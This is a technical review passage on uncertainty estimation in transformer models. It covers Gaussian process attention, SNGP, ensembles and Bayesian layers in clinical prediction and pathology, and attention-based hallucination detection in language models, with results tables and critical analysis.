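*Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Chen and Li, 2023) starts from kernel attention, which computes $\sum_j K(q,k_j)\,v_j$ without normalisation. The Gaussian process mean has the same form if the values are $v=(\mathbf K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y$. In the example, these values are −0.720 and 1.306, and the sum at 0.6 is $0.835\times(-0.720)+0.923\times1.306=0.60$, as in the table. A network can learn the values directly, so it needs no matrix inverse to compute the mean. Treating the output as a Gaussian process mean also makes the matching variance formula available.

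This equivalence holds for kernel attention but not for ordinary softmax attention. A covariance must also be symmetric, so queries and keys have to share one learned projection. For both reasons, Chen and Li could not start from a pretrained transformer and trained their models from scratch.

In self-attention with a shared projection, every query coincides with a key. Chen and Li's first version has the covariance

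$$\mathbf K_{qq}+\mathbf K_{qk}\big(\mathbf K_{kk}^{-1}S\,\mathbf K_{kk}^{-1}-\mathbf K_{kk}^{-1}\big)\mathbf K_{kq},$$

where $S$ is a covariance that the network learns. When the queries equal the keys, all the kernel terms cancel and only $S$ is left, so distance has no direct effect on the variance. This version is also slow, because its computation grows with the cube of the number of tokens, and it fits the data poorly.

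The recommended version adds a small set of global keys that all inputs share, between 5 and 50 per attention head in the main experiments, and computes the variance from these keys alone. The keys summarize the training data, so the variance can rise for a query unlike any of them. The computation grows with the number of global keys times the square of the number of tokens. On small photographs, training took 139 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 31 seconds for kernel attention without the variance.

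The choice of kernel also affects how to interpret the variance. For images, Chen and Li used a Gaussian kernel, which falls toward zero with distance. For text, they used an exponential of a dot product, which does not. With that kernel, the prior variance $K(q,q)$ grows with the norm of the query vector, so a high variance for a sentence may reflect a large norm rather than an unfamiliar sentence.

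The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Log loss is the cross-entropy on test images, and lower is better. The last two columns give the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) and from pictures of house numbers (SVHN). Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images.

| Model | Accuracy | Log loss | AUROC, other objects | AUROC, house numbers |
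|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 74.4% | 2.29 | 0.689 | 0.698 |
| Kernel attention | 78.1% | 1.34 | 0.721 | 0.748 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.743 | 0.686 |
| Sparse Gaussian process attention | 77.9% | 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.720 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.4% | 0.69 | 0.776 | 0.782 |
| *With augmentation:* softmax attention | 89.0% | 0.61 | 0.825 | 0.874 |
| Sparse Gaussian process attention | 84.8% | 0.45 | 0.801 | 0.875 |
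| Deep ensemble | 86.5% | 0.41 | 0.823 | 0.920 |

Without augmentation, the Gaussian process greatly improved log loss, but it was worse than plain kernel attention at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar. House numbers resemble the training photographs least, so they should suit a distance-aware method best. With augmentation, ordinary softmax attention was 4 percentage points more accurate and about as good at detecting unfamiliar images. Chen and Li left softmax attention out of their main comparison because kernel attention beat it on most tasks, but it did not do so on this one.

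The image tests also used the entropy of the prediction as the detection score, not the Gaussian process variance. In a regression task on molecules that did use the variance of the prediction, the method performed about as well as Monte Carlo dropout.

### Queries and keys with different roles

Ordinary attention is asymmetric, so one visit can attend strongly to another that hardly attends to it. Using the same projection for queries and keys forces the attention scores to be symmetric before normalisation. *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this restriction by using two Gaussian processes.

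Suppose the first of two visits gives weights of 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to the second, while the second gives 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to itself. The attention matrix $A$ is not symmetric, but two products formed from it are:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\quad AA^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.82&0.58\\0.58&0.52\end{pmatrix},\quad A^\top A=\begin{pmatrix}1.17&0.33\\0.33&0.17\end{pmatrix}.$$

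The first product compares visits by which visits they attend to, and the second by which visits attend to them. Both are valid covariance matrices, and the method builds a Gaussian process on each and combines their outputs. It represents both processes using the few singular vectors of $A$ with the largest singular values, so the only matrix it has to invert is diagonal.

As a result, the method is much faster than sparse Gaussian process attention. In a test on film reviews with a single attention layer, a pass through the training data took 32 seconds instead of 1,662. An ordinary transformer took 17. In deeper networks, Chen and colleagues usually change only the last attention layer, which saves further time.

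However, the method also drops the part of the variance that the chosen directions do not explain. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that the omitted part is small when a few directions describe the attention matrix well. In a sparse Gaussian process, though, this part grows far from the data. Dropping it in the two-patient example would reduce the variance at 10 from 1 to almost 0. The simplification may therefore understate uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs, even if it is harmless for familiar ones.

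On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report the following results, with ECE in percentage points and the AUROC for detecting three kinds of unfamiliar image:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | House numbers | Other objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 83.5% | 12.9 | 0.866 | 0.815 | 0.875 |
| Paired Gaussian processes | 84.7% | 10.6 | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.915 |
| Deep ensemble | 86.4% | 10.0 | 0.907 | 0.852 | 0.903 |
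| Ensemble of paired Gaussian processes | 87.6% | 8.2 | 0.882 | 0.854 | 0.932 |

Temperature scaling alone reduced the ordinary transformer's ECE to 9.5, a larger improvement than the paired Gaussian processes achieved. But the new attention improved a deep ensemble on most measures, so combining the two can help.

Correlated Gaussian process attention removes the symmetry restriction in another way, by treating the query and key functions as two transformations of one hidden Gaussian process. The layer first uses the keys and values to estimate the hidden function at a set of shared points, then uses those estimates to predict the output at the queries. Each step requires inverting a matrix, so the exact version takes a lot of computation for long inputs.

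### Passing uncertainty between layers

When every layer is a Gaussian process, each one receives uncertain features from the layer below. Chen and Li handle this by drawing random outputs and passing them to the next layer. In *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) argue that separate Gaussian processes lose the correlations between layers that the transformer learned in training. They found that the correlation between early and late features fell quickly in a network with paired Gaussian processes in all seven layers.

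A transformer block normally applies attention first and a feedforward network second. Dao and colleagues move the boundaries between blocks so that each block ends with attention. This leaves the calculation unchanged, but each block now produces a normal distribution over features, given the features it receives:

$$p(X_{t-1}\mid X_t)=\mathcal N\big(m_t(X_t),\,\sigma_t(X_t)\big).$$

The sequence resembles a diffusion model, which generates an image through many small random steps. Dao and colleagues then train one smaller network, DIRECTOR, to reproduce all the steps while also predicting the correct label. For images, DIRECTOR has 2.7 million parameters and the original transformer has 6.2 million. The method still requires training a transformer first, then training DIRECTOR to copy it.

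The next table shows how DIRECTOR changed three kinds of starting network on CIFAR-10. The last two columns again give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | House numbers | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 83.8% | 12.5 | 0.871 | 0.884 |
| with DIRECTOR | 85.7% | 9.7 | 0.832 | 0.840 |
| Gaussian processes in last layer | 84.5% | 10.9 | 0.753 | 0.856 |
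| with DIRECTOR | 86.5% | 8.6 | 0.907 | 0.894 |
| Gaussian processes in all seven layers | 82.7% | 7.0 | 0.772 | 0.770 |
| with DIRECTOR | 84.7% | 5.2 | 0.793 | 0.868 |

DIRECTOR improved accuracy and calibration in all three cases. Using Gaussian processes in every layer gave the best calibration on familiar images but made the network worse than an ordinary transformer at detecting unfamiliar images of house numbers and scenes. The detection results varied greatly between training runs, with a standard error of 0.21 for house numbers in the last row.

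On corrupted photographs, both models were badly overconfident. DIRECTOR's ECE was only 2 points lower than the ordinary transformer's (22.3 versus 24.3), and its accuracy was slightly worse (68.9% versus 69.7%).

### Linear cost with random features

Long patient records and large images make even quadratic scaling a problem. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by approximating the kernel. It represents each token $x$ by $M$ features, the cosines and sines of $\omega\cdot x$ for randomly drawn frequency vectors $\omega$. The dot product of two tokens' features approximates the kernel between them. An algebraic identity then makes it possible to invert an $M\times M$ matrix instead of an $L\times L$ one, where $L$ is the number of tokens.

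For $L$ tokens and $M$ features, the number of operations becomes proportional to $LM^2$ instead of $L^3$. With 10,000 tokens and 100 features, this is roughly $10^8$ operations instead of $10^{12}$. In timing tests, sparse Gaussian process attention slowed down sharply beyond about 500 tokens, while the new method's running time grew in proportion to the number of tokens.

Mahfoozi and colleagues also applied the approximation to correlated Gaussian processes. The table gives results for clean and the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with ECE in percentage points.

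| Model | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 71.5% | 6.5 | 50.3% | 20.9 |
| Sparse Gaussian process attention | 66.5% | 2.5 | 44.1% | 16.1 |
| Random features | 75.9% | 4.6 | 51.4% | 16.0 |
| Random features, correlated | 73.7% | 6.6 | 49.0% | 19.7 |

The basic random-feature version combined the best accuracy with good calibration, but its confidence on the corrupted images was still off by 16 points on average. The correlated version worked better on text and had the lowest ECE on two of the three datasets. The comparison does not include a deep ensemble. It also does not test whether a model can detect new kinds of objects, because the corrupted photographs show familiar ones.

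In the basic version, the observations are the tokens of the current input, and because queries and keys share a projection, each token counts as an observation of itself. Its variance therefore cannot exceed $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is about 0.09 for a noise variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.1, however unusual the input is. The kernel also depends only on differences between tokens, so the variances would stay the same if every patch of an image moved by the same amount in the layer's feature space, even far from anything in training.

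The variance thus indicates how isolated a patch is within its own image. Consistent with this, when Mahfoozi and colleagues added noise to 12 of an image's 256 patches, the variance rose mainly around those patches. The variance could help locate one odd measurement in an otherwise ordinary record, but it does not reliably show that the patient as a whole is unlike those in the training data.

### Distance awareness at the output

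Spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keep the attention formula unchanged and put a Gaussian process at the output. The observations are then the training cases themselves. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance of the log-odds is approximately

$$\phi^\top\Big(I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi ,$$

where $\phi$ is a random-feature description of the new patient, $\phi_i$ describes training patient $i$, and $p_i$ is that patient's predicted risk. Training patients reduce the variance in the directions where they lie. In a direction that none of them occupy, it keeps its starting value. A single run of the network is enough to compute it.

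This works only if the network's features keep unlike patients apart. Many networks add each block's result to its input, so the block computes $h(x)=x+g(x)$. SNGP uses spectral normalisation, which caps how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector, to keep the changes made by $g$ small. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $\alpha<1$, then

$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le(1+\alpha)\,\|x-x'\| .$$

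The lower limit prevents two different inputs from being mapped to the same features, but it weakens as blocks are added. With $\alpha=0.5$ and six blocks, the network can shrink one distance to 1/64 and multiply another by about 11. Two patients whose measurements are equally far from the training data could therefore have feature distances that differ by a factor of 729.

The original transformer weakens the guarantee further because it applies layer normalisation after every addition. Layer normalisation gives a vector and its double the same output, so the lower limit no longer holds.

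SNGP's design brought no clear benefit in tests by other groups. In Chen and Li's experiments without augmentation, its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.714, below plain kernel attention's 0.748. On Mahfoozi and colleagues' most corrupted images, its ECE was 20.7 points, almost the same as the ordinary transformer's 20.9. The next section covers its results on clinical data.

### Pathology slides

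Pathologists often record a diagnosis for a whole tissue slide without marking where the tumour is. A model can divide the slide into thousands of patches and use attention to decide how much each patch contributes. In 2023, Schmidt, Morales-Álvarez and Molina used a Gaussian process to produce the attention scores, whereas the transformer methods above use one to produce the layer's output.

For each patch, the model computes a mean score and a variance from the patch's similarity to a set of learned reference points. Like uncertainty-aware attention, it then draws random scores repeatedly to show how much the diagnosis depends on uncertain weights. In cancer-detection experiments, uncertain predictions were more often wrong.

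Unlike the free variance in uncertainty-aware attention, this variance depends on similarity to the reference points, so it can rise for a patch containing ink or folded tissue. But softmax can give a noisy score more average weight than a steady score with the same mean, as in the earlier example of ten visits. An unfamiliar patch may therefore make the prediction less certain and also influence it more, so the doctor needs to see the variance for the slide as well as the average prediction.

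### Distance and clinical unfamiliarity

The main objection to all these methods is that distance between learned features may poorly reflect how unusual a patient is. Suppose potassium hardly varied in the training records, so the network learned to ignore it. A new patient with dangerously high potassium and otherwise ordinary results would then have features close to those of past patients. If the features placed this patient at 0.6 in the two-patient example, the variance would be 0.09, although no past patient had potassium that high.

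False alarms are also possible, because a new scanner or laboratory can shift every measurement without making the predictions worse. A distance-based detector raised such alarms on diabetes readmissions, as described earlier.

SNGP preserves distances between the original inputs, but these may not be meaningful either. A rise in blood potassium from 4 to 7 millimoles per litre can be fatal, while the same rise in glucose is normal after a meal. Rescaling each measurement by its usual range helps in this case, but not much with results that are ordinary individually and alarming in combination.

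The choice of kernel width also affects the variance. In the two-patient example, increasing the width from 1 to 10 would lower the variance at input 10 from 1 to 0.60. Training usually selects the width that best predicts known outcomes, which may not be the width that best identifies unfamiliar patients.

Chen and Li acknowledge much of the problem. They expect the variance to rise for inputs far from the global keys, but concede that it is less obvious what kind of similarity a kernel on learned features measures. They suggest adding SNGP's distance preservation where ordinary distance between inputs is meaningful, and leave open what to do for other kinds of data.

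A direct clinical test would exclude all patients with one disease from training, then check whether the variance rises more for them than for patients from a new hospital with diseases that were in the training data. The experiments on Gaussian process transformers described here used photographs, text and molecules, so they do not show whether this would happen.

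## Ensembles and Bayesian layers in clinical models

Gaussian process attention requires a new attention layer and often a model trained from scratch. A hospital with a working transformer might prefer to keep its existing attention layers and estimate uncertainty another way. It could train several networks and compare their predictions, make only the last layers random, or put SNGP's distance-aware layer at the output. How well these methods work depends on whether the aim is to find likely errors in predictions for ordinary patients or to recognise unusual patients.

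### An intensive care transformer

In *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) predicted whether intensive care patients would die in hospital, using 17 kinds of measurement from the first 48 hours of each stay. The records of 21,139 patients came from MIMIC-III, which covers one hospital in Boston.

Their ensemble consisted of 33 transformers, the best from a search over network sizes. Each transformer has its own attention weights, which are fixed for a given patient. The second model was a single transformer with two Bayesian layers just before the output. In a Bayesian layer, each parameter has a learned mean and standard deviation, and the model draws new values for every run. The earlier layers are not random, so the attention weights for a given patient are the same in every run.

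The ensemble had an AUROC of 0.868 and the Bayesian model 0.862, close to the 0.870 of the best model published with the benchmark. Lindenmeyer and colleagues then excluded the half of patients with the highest mutual information, the measure of disagreement from the first section. Among the remaining patients, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.056 higher than among all patients, and the Bayesian model's was 0.037 higher.

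However, mutual information also depends on the predicted risk. Suppose two networks differ by 1 in the log-odds of death:

| Log-odds from the two networks | Predicted risks | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 38% and 62% | 0.044 |
| −4.5 and −3.5 | 1.1% and 2.9% | 0.003 |

The same gap produces about 14 times as much mutual information for the patient near 50%. Discarding patients with high mutual information therefore tends to remove those with mid-range risks, whose outcomes are hard to predict however much data the model is trained on.

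To isolate the effect of disagreement, the researchers grouped patients with similar predicted risks and discarded the half of each group with the most disagreement. This left the mix of predicted risks roughly unchanged. The table shows how AUROC changed under each rule.

| Score used to discard half the patients | Ensemble | Bayesian layers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | +0.075 | +0.073 |
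| Mutual information | +0.056 | +0.037 |
| Mutual information, among similar risks | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Variance of the log-odds | −0.056 | −0.092 |
| Variance of the log-odds, among similar risks | +0.006 | −0.003 |

The entropy of the averaged prediction, which does not measure disagreement, worked best. The variance of the log-odds worsened results because it was largest for patients with very high or very low predicted risks, who are the easiest to classify. Among patients with similar risks, neither measure of disagreement helped much. For comparison, the ensemble's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.011 across test splits.

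Disagreement among 33 networks therefore added little information beyond the predicted risk about which ordinary predictions to doubt. Lindenmeyer and colleagues conclude more broadly that neither method reliably represents epistemic uncertainty.

### Networks that interpolate alike

Their explanation is that training removes the variety an ensemble depends on. Networks with the common ReLU activation compute functions made of straight pieces. The training loss does not reward networks for differing where there are no data, so they all tend to connect the known points in the same simple way.

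In a toy example, small clusters of points lie at whole numbers along a line, with values that alternate between 1 and −1. The cluster at 0 has the value 1, and its neighbours at −1 and 1 have the value −1. If the cluster at 0 is missing from the training data, a network that interpolates linearly between the neighbouring clusters predicts −1 there. Other networks that interpolate the same way make the same mistake, so their agreement looks like certainty.

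An ensemble's predictions may differ more for extreme values than in the gaps between known cases, because small differences in slope can move the predictions further apart with distance from the outermost clusters. Lindenmeyer and colleagues consider the gaps more important in medicine, where a patient may have ordinary values for every measurement but in a combination that no earlier patient had.

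The paper calls this argument heuristic. The argument explains how an ensemble can fail, but its example, a line with missing clusters, is much simpler than 48 hours of hospital measurements. It does not establish how often real networks agree on wrong predictions for unfamiliar patients.

### What the isolation test can detect

The 2024 experiment did not test the models on unfamiliar patients either. The discarded patients came from the same hospital database as the training patients, and the researchers had not selected them for any unusual feature. Little disagreement between the models about these patients could mean either that the models had few gaps in what they had learned from the training data, or that their disagreement failed to reveal those gaps.

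The isolation test also has a more basic limit. Suppose two patients have an average predicted risk of death of 30%. All the networks predict 30% for the first patient, while half predict 10% and half predict 50% for the second. If each half is equally likely to be right, the second patient's chance of dying is also 30%. Discarding that patient would not improve the remaining predictions on average, even though the second patient's risk is clearly more uncertain.

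Even an exact Bayesian calculation would therefore gain little or nothing on this test. A gain appears when the networks' averaged prediction is less accurate for patients on whom they disagree, which is a fault in that prediction. Disagreement may still track missing knowledge when the gain is near zero.

The results for the Bayesian layers also provide little evidence about random attention. If the transformer's attention leaves out a dangerous potassium reading, every draw of the last two layers starts from features that omit it. The ensemble is a better test of random attention because its members can attend to different measurements.

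### Patients made to look unfamiliar

A year later, the same group tested unfamiliar patients. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2025) used the same 21,139 patients to compare an ensemble of eight transformers with the averaged results of four SNGP transformers. The two approaches predicted death about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.858 and 0.855.

The researchers altered patient records in two ways. In one test they replaced some or all of a patient's measurements with random numbers. In the other they swapped in measurements from other patients, so each entry was realistic but the combination might not be. They set the alarm threshold to flag 30% of ordinary test patients, so a score that did not respond to the changes would miss about 70% of the altered patients.

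| Altered patients missed | Ensemble | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1.62% | 0.615% |
| Measurements from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

SNGP did better than the ensemble on both tests, and their ranges across repeated runs did not overlap. But the ensemble still caught about two-thirds of the patients with swapped measurements and nearly all of those with random numbers. Disagreement among its networks, measured by the spread of their outputs, therefore contained information about unfamiliar patients, so the 2024 paper's blanket conclusion is too strong.

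Worryingly, the ensemble failed to flag some patients even when more than half of their measurements were random numbers. SNGP flagged all the patients whose data were this heavily altered.

The swapped records imperfectly represent real unfamiliar patients. Heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation make up most of the data, and swapping one normal heart rate for another may change nothing important. Some missed patients may therefore not have been unusual. Other swaps may combine measurements that could never occur together, which in practice would more likely indicate a data-entry error than a rare disease.

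SNGP's theory requires a guarantee that the network preserves distances between inputs, which the transformer used by Lindenmeyer and colleagues lacked. They constrained the feedforward layers but kept ordinary attention because no distance-preserving version was widely accepted. The transformer also averages its tokens before the output, which can make different records look alike. For example, heart rates of 60 and 100 have the same average as two readings of 80.

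An output layer cannot recover a difference that earlier layers have removed. In *Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2021) similarly argued that a network with a Gaussian process on top captures only the uncertainty in its final features. They therefore combined the Gaussian process with a Bayesian network underneath.

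### The prostate cancer study

In the prostate cancer study from the first section, Blattmann and colleagues found that an ensemble, a Bayesian network and SNGP had about the same AUROC but disagreed about which men were uncertain cases. The inputs were 34 features, such as tumour stage, treatment and smoking history. All the models used fully connected layers and none used attention, so the study doesn't test how these methods work with a transformer.

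Nobody knows the correct epistemic uncertainty for a real patient, so the researchers judged it indirectly. They sorted the men by the variance of the predicted log-odds and calculated the log loss in overlapping groups, each containing a third of the men. With SNGP, predictions worsened as the variance rose, but with the other two methods they improved, because the variance was often highest for men with predicted risks near 0 or 1.

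This comparison has the same weakness that the isolation test was meant to remove. A man with a very low predicted risk usually has a low log loss, even if little evidence supports the prediction. Blattmann and colleagues recognised that sparse evidence and noisy outcomes might be hard to tell apart in the real data, so they also made an artificial dataset in which the probability of the outcome and the density of the data varied independently along two axes.

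On the artificial data, SNGP's variance rose where the data were sparse and hardly responded to noise in the outcomes. The variance of the ensemble and the Bayesian network rose with the noise and depended only weakly on data density. These results are better evidence than the ranking of real patients because the experimenters controlled both density and noise. However, the data had only two dimensions, in which distance has an obvious meaning.

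The paper traces the ensemble's behaviour to the shape of the training loss. When a predicted probability $p$ is near 0 or 1, a change in the log-odds barely alters the loss, so separate networks can settle on different values. Under a standard approximation,

$$\text{Var}(\text{log-odds})\propto\frac{1}{p(1-p)} .$$

The variance is about 25 times as large at a risk of 1% as at 50%. Blattmann and colleagues treat this dependence as a bias, but some of it reflects real uncertainty. If 50 of 100 similar patients die, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of 0.2. If only one dies, the standard error is about 1.0, because it is hard to estimate how rare an event is from a single death. The ensemble's weak response to sparse data is the more serious fault.

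The researchers describe their results as evidence rather than a definitive ranking of the methods, because they tested one clinical task and a limited set of architectures.

### Lung cancer slides

SNGP has also worked with attention models in pathology. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer on tissue slides. It uses SNGP, removes ambiguous image tiles, and applies conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible diagnoses chosen to contain the right one at a specified rate.

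The researchers first tested SNGP alone in an image network without attention. It raised per-patient accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5% on the main dataset, where Monte Carlo dropout performed about as well as the ordinary network. On slides from a separate collection, SNGP was 4.9% more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout. It was about five times faster because it needs only one run. The comparison did not include a deep ensemble.

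They then applied TRUECAM to pretrained pathology models, including two (UNI and CONCH) that use attention to combine the tiles of a slide. The next table gives the AUROC for recognising slides outside the model's task, such as lung tissue without cancer. One score uses SNGP's variance and the other uses the predicted probabilities.

| Model with TRUECAM | Variance | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
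| Image network without attention | 0.910 | 0.960 |
| UNI with attention | 0.983 | 0.967 |
| CONCH with attention | 0.993 | 0.854 |

The variance was the better signal for the two attention models but not for the older network, so the quality of the underlying features seems to matter as much as the distance-aware layer. To catch 98% of the out-of-scope slides, the older network had to reject 13.1% of the slides it should have accepted.

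TRUECAM leaves the attention formula unchanged but removes ambiguous tiles before they reach the attention layer. With these tiles removed, pathologists considered a larger share of the most attended tiles relevant. Uncertainty estimated outside the attention layer can thus make the attention weights more plausible by limiting which inputs receive weight. The accuracy gains of the attention models came from SNGP and tile removal together, so they do not show how much SNGP contributed alone.

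### Results in favour of ensembles

Lindenmeyer and colleagues also cite earlier work on health records with more favourable results. In a 2020 dissertation, Riyi Qiu applied dropout and ensembles to recurrent networks and found that discarding uncertain cases considerably improved predictions. Results from the cardiac surgery study described earlier also favoured an ensemble of decision-tree models over an attention network.

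These findings matter for practice, but they do not establish that disagreement measures missing knowledge, because in both cases the score may have worked mainly by being higher for patients at intermediate risk. Image tests provide more direct evidence because they used kinds of object that were not in the training data. In those tests, deep ensembles often detected unfamiliar inputs better than Gaussian process attention did.

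### CURA

In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a classifier's confidence to match its errors. They first fine-tuned three language models for medical text (BioGPT, BioClinicalBERT and ClinicalBERT) on hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same source as MIMIC-III. They then froze the models, trained 32 small classifiers on top and averaged the classifiers' predictions. Freezing the models left their attention layers unchanged during this second stage.

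The training objective adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss. The first compares the normalised entropy $u$ of a prediction with the probability $a$ that the model gave to the actual outcome:

$$-(1-a)\ln u-a\ln(1-u).$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions made with high confidence and correct ones made with low confidence. The second term pulls the prediction towards the event rate of the 100 or 200 most similar training patients, and has more influence where their outcomes are mixed.

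Wang and colleagues compared CURA with Monte Carlo dropout, with the same classifiers trained on cross-entropy alone, and with what they call a deep ensemble. This ensemble is five classifiers trained separately on the same frozen language model. Its members therefore share attention weights, which makes it a weaker test than an ensemble of separate transformers.

The table gives BioGPT's Brier scores, where lower is better. The column "Event rate for all" shows the score from ignoring the notes and giving every patient the average risk.

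| Task | Events | Event rate for all | Cross-entropy only | Five classifiers | Monte Carlo dropout | CURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.029 |
| Over a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.106 | 0.085 |
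| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

CURA had the best Brier score among the trained models on every task. It also raised the AUROC for death within 7 days from 0.852 to 0.892, though AUROC hardly changed with the other two language models. Training the classifiers took 0.94 GPU hours, compared with 4.43 for the five-classifier ensemble.

Every model in the table, including CURA, did worse than giving all patients the average risk. A likely cause is that Wang and colleagues weighted the loss by class, which usually means counting rare events more heavily. If a death counted ten times as much as a survival, a model would minimize the loss by predicting about 9% for a patient whose true risk is 1%. The study does not compare CURA with temperature scaling or with a simple correction for the class weights.

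CURA's first added term also has its minimum away from the true risk. For a patient with a 1% risk, its average value is lowest at a prediction of about 0.06%. Class weighting can thus push predictions up while this term pushes them down, and the balance depends on settings the designers chose. The second term has a very small weight. If a patient died and 10% of their neighbours did too, it would in effect change the patient's training label from 1 to 0.996. It is therefore surprising that this term alone lowered the Brier score for 7-day deaths from 0.032 to 0.023.

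The paper also measures false reassurance, the share of patients with the event for whom both the predicted risk and the normalised entropy were below 0.1. But entropy depends only on the predicted risk and falls below 0.1 when that risk is below about 1.3%, so the test has only one effective threshold. A model that predicted the true average risk of 0.88% for everyone in the 7-day task would be counted as giving false reassurance for every patient who died. Because a model can improve on this measure by exaggerating risks, CURA's lower rates on four of five tasks are not enough to show that its uncertainty estimates are better.

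Two of the tasks are also unrealistic as forecasts, because the patient's time in intensive care and time of discharge are already known when a clinician writes the discharge summary. None of the reported tests used notes from another hospital. CURA looks up similar patients only during training, so it cannot directly detect when a new patient resembles none of the training patients.

### Cheaper ensembles from attention heads

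A true ensemble of transformers varies the attention weights but multiplies the computation required. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation with Hydra Ensembles, a method that makes three copies of a trained transformer and removes different attention heads from each. After optional fine-tuning, the method merges the copies into one network that keeps the remaining heads separate and averages the feedforward layers' parameters.

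The merged network took 1.07 times as long to run as a single transformer, while a deep ensemble of three took almost three times as long. The next table gives accuracy on two sets of photographs and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet detection | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single transformer | 80.7% | 0.844 | 92.2% | 0.855 |
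| Deep ensemble | 82.2% | 0.855 | 93.5% | 0.861 |
| Hydra, removing the least important heads | 81.2% | 0.854 | 92.0% | 0.889 |
| Hydra, keeping heads that help uncertainty | 80.9% | 0.863 | 92.1% | 0.894 |
| One pruned network, keeping heads that help uncertainty | 80.2% | 0.857 | 91.7% | 0.898 |

The deep ensemble was the most accurate, but both versions of Hydra matched or beat it at detecting unfamiliar images. Much of this gain came from choosing the right heads. On CIFAR-100, a single pruned network detected unfamiliar images slightly better than the merged three. Averaging helped more on film reviews, where Hydra's detection AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.750 for a single pruned network and 0.702 for the original.

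The versions that choose which attention heads to keep by their effect on uncertainty need validation data containing noisy or unfamiliar examples. A hospital would have to collect such cases first, and the chosen heads might not suit patients who are unfamiliar in other ways. The simpler version, which removes the heads that least affect the ordinary loss, needs no such examples. It detected unfamiliar images about as well as the deep ensemble on ImageNet and better on CIFAR-100.

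Gabetni and colleagues also found that some heads are specialised for estimating uncertainty and that removing them is especially harmful. In an image model used without further training, removing heads by ordinary importance lowered average accuracy from 73.7% to 60.8% and raised the expected calibration error from 8.7 to 13.8 percentage points. With Hydra's choice of heads, accuracy was 74.0% and the calibration error fell to 3.5 points, compared with 4.0 for temperature scaling.

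## Reading uncertainty from attention in language models

Language models often give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often this happens among the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Any model can reach a low rate by declining almost everything, so a low rate does not require much knowledge. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

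Training several large language models to compare their answers is usually too expensive, so researchers look for warning signs in a single model. Some use attention weights. They claim only that the pattern of weights tends to change when the model is about to make a mistake, not that a weight measures the model's uncertainty.

An attention signal can be a useful sign of uncertainty without being a probability, just as a temperature of 39 °C suggests an infection without giving the chance of one. Converting the signal into a probability requires comparing it with answers already marked right or wrong, and the conversion may fail on kinds of text that the comparison didn't include.

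### How RAUQ works

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) presents RAUQ, the best-tested method of this kind. Unlike UAT-LITE, RAUQ reads the attention weights without changing them.

In the opening example of a paper by Vazhentsev and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B generates the answer that Henry VIII is holding a falcon in a portrait, when he is actually holding gloves and a dagger. In one attention head, each new token (a word or part of a word) gives a large weight to the token just before it, but that weight drops sharply at "falcon". Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that a model without the facts relies less on the words it has just generated and more on what is commonly associated with the topic. But the weight might also drop wherever an answer introduces a new name or number, whether or not it is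 correct.

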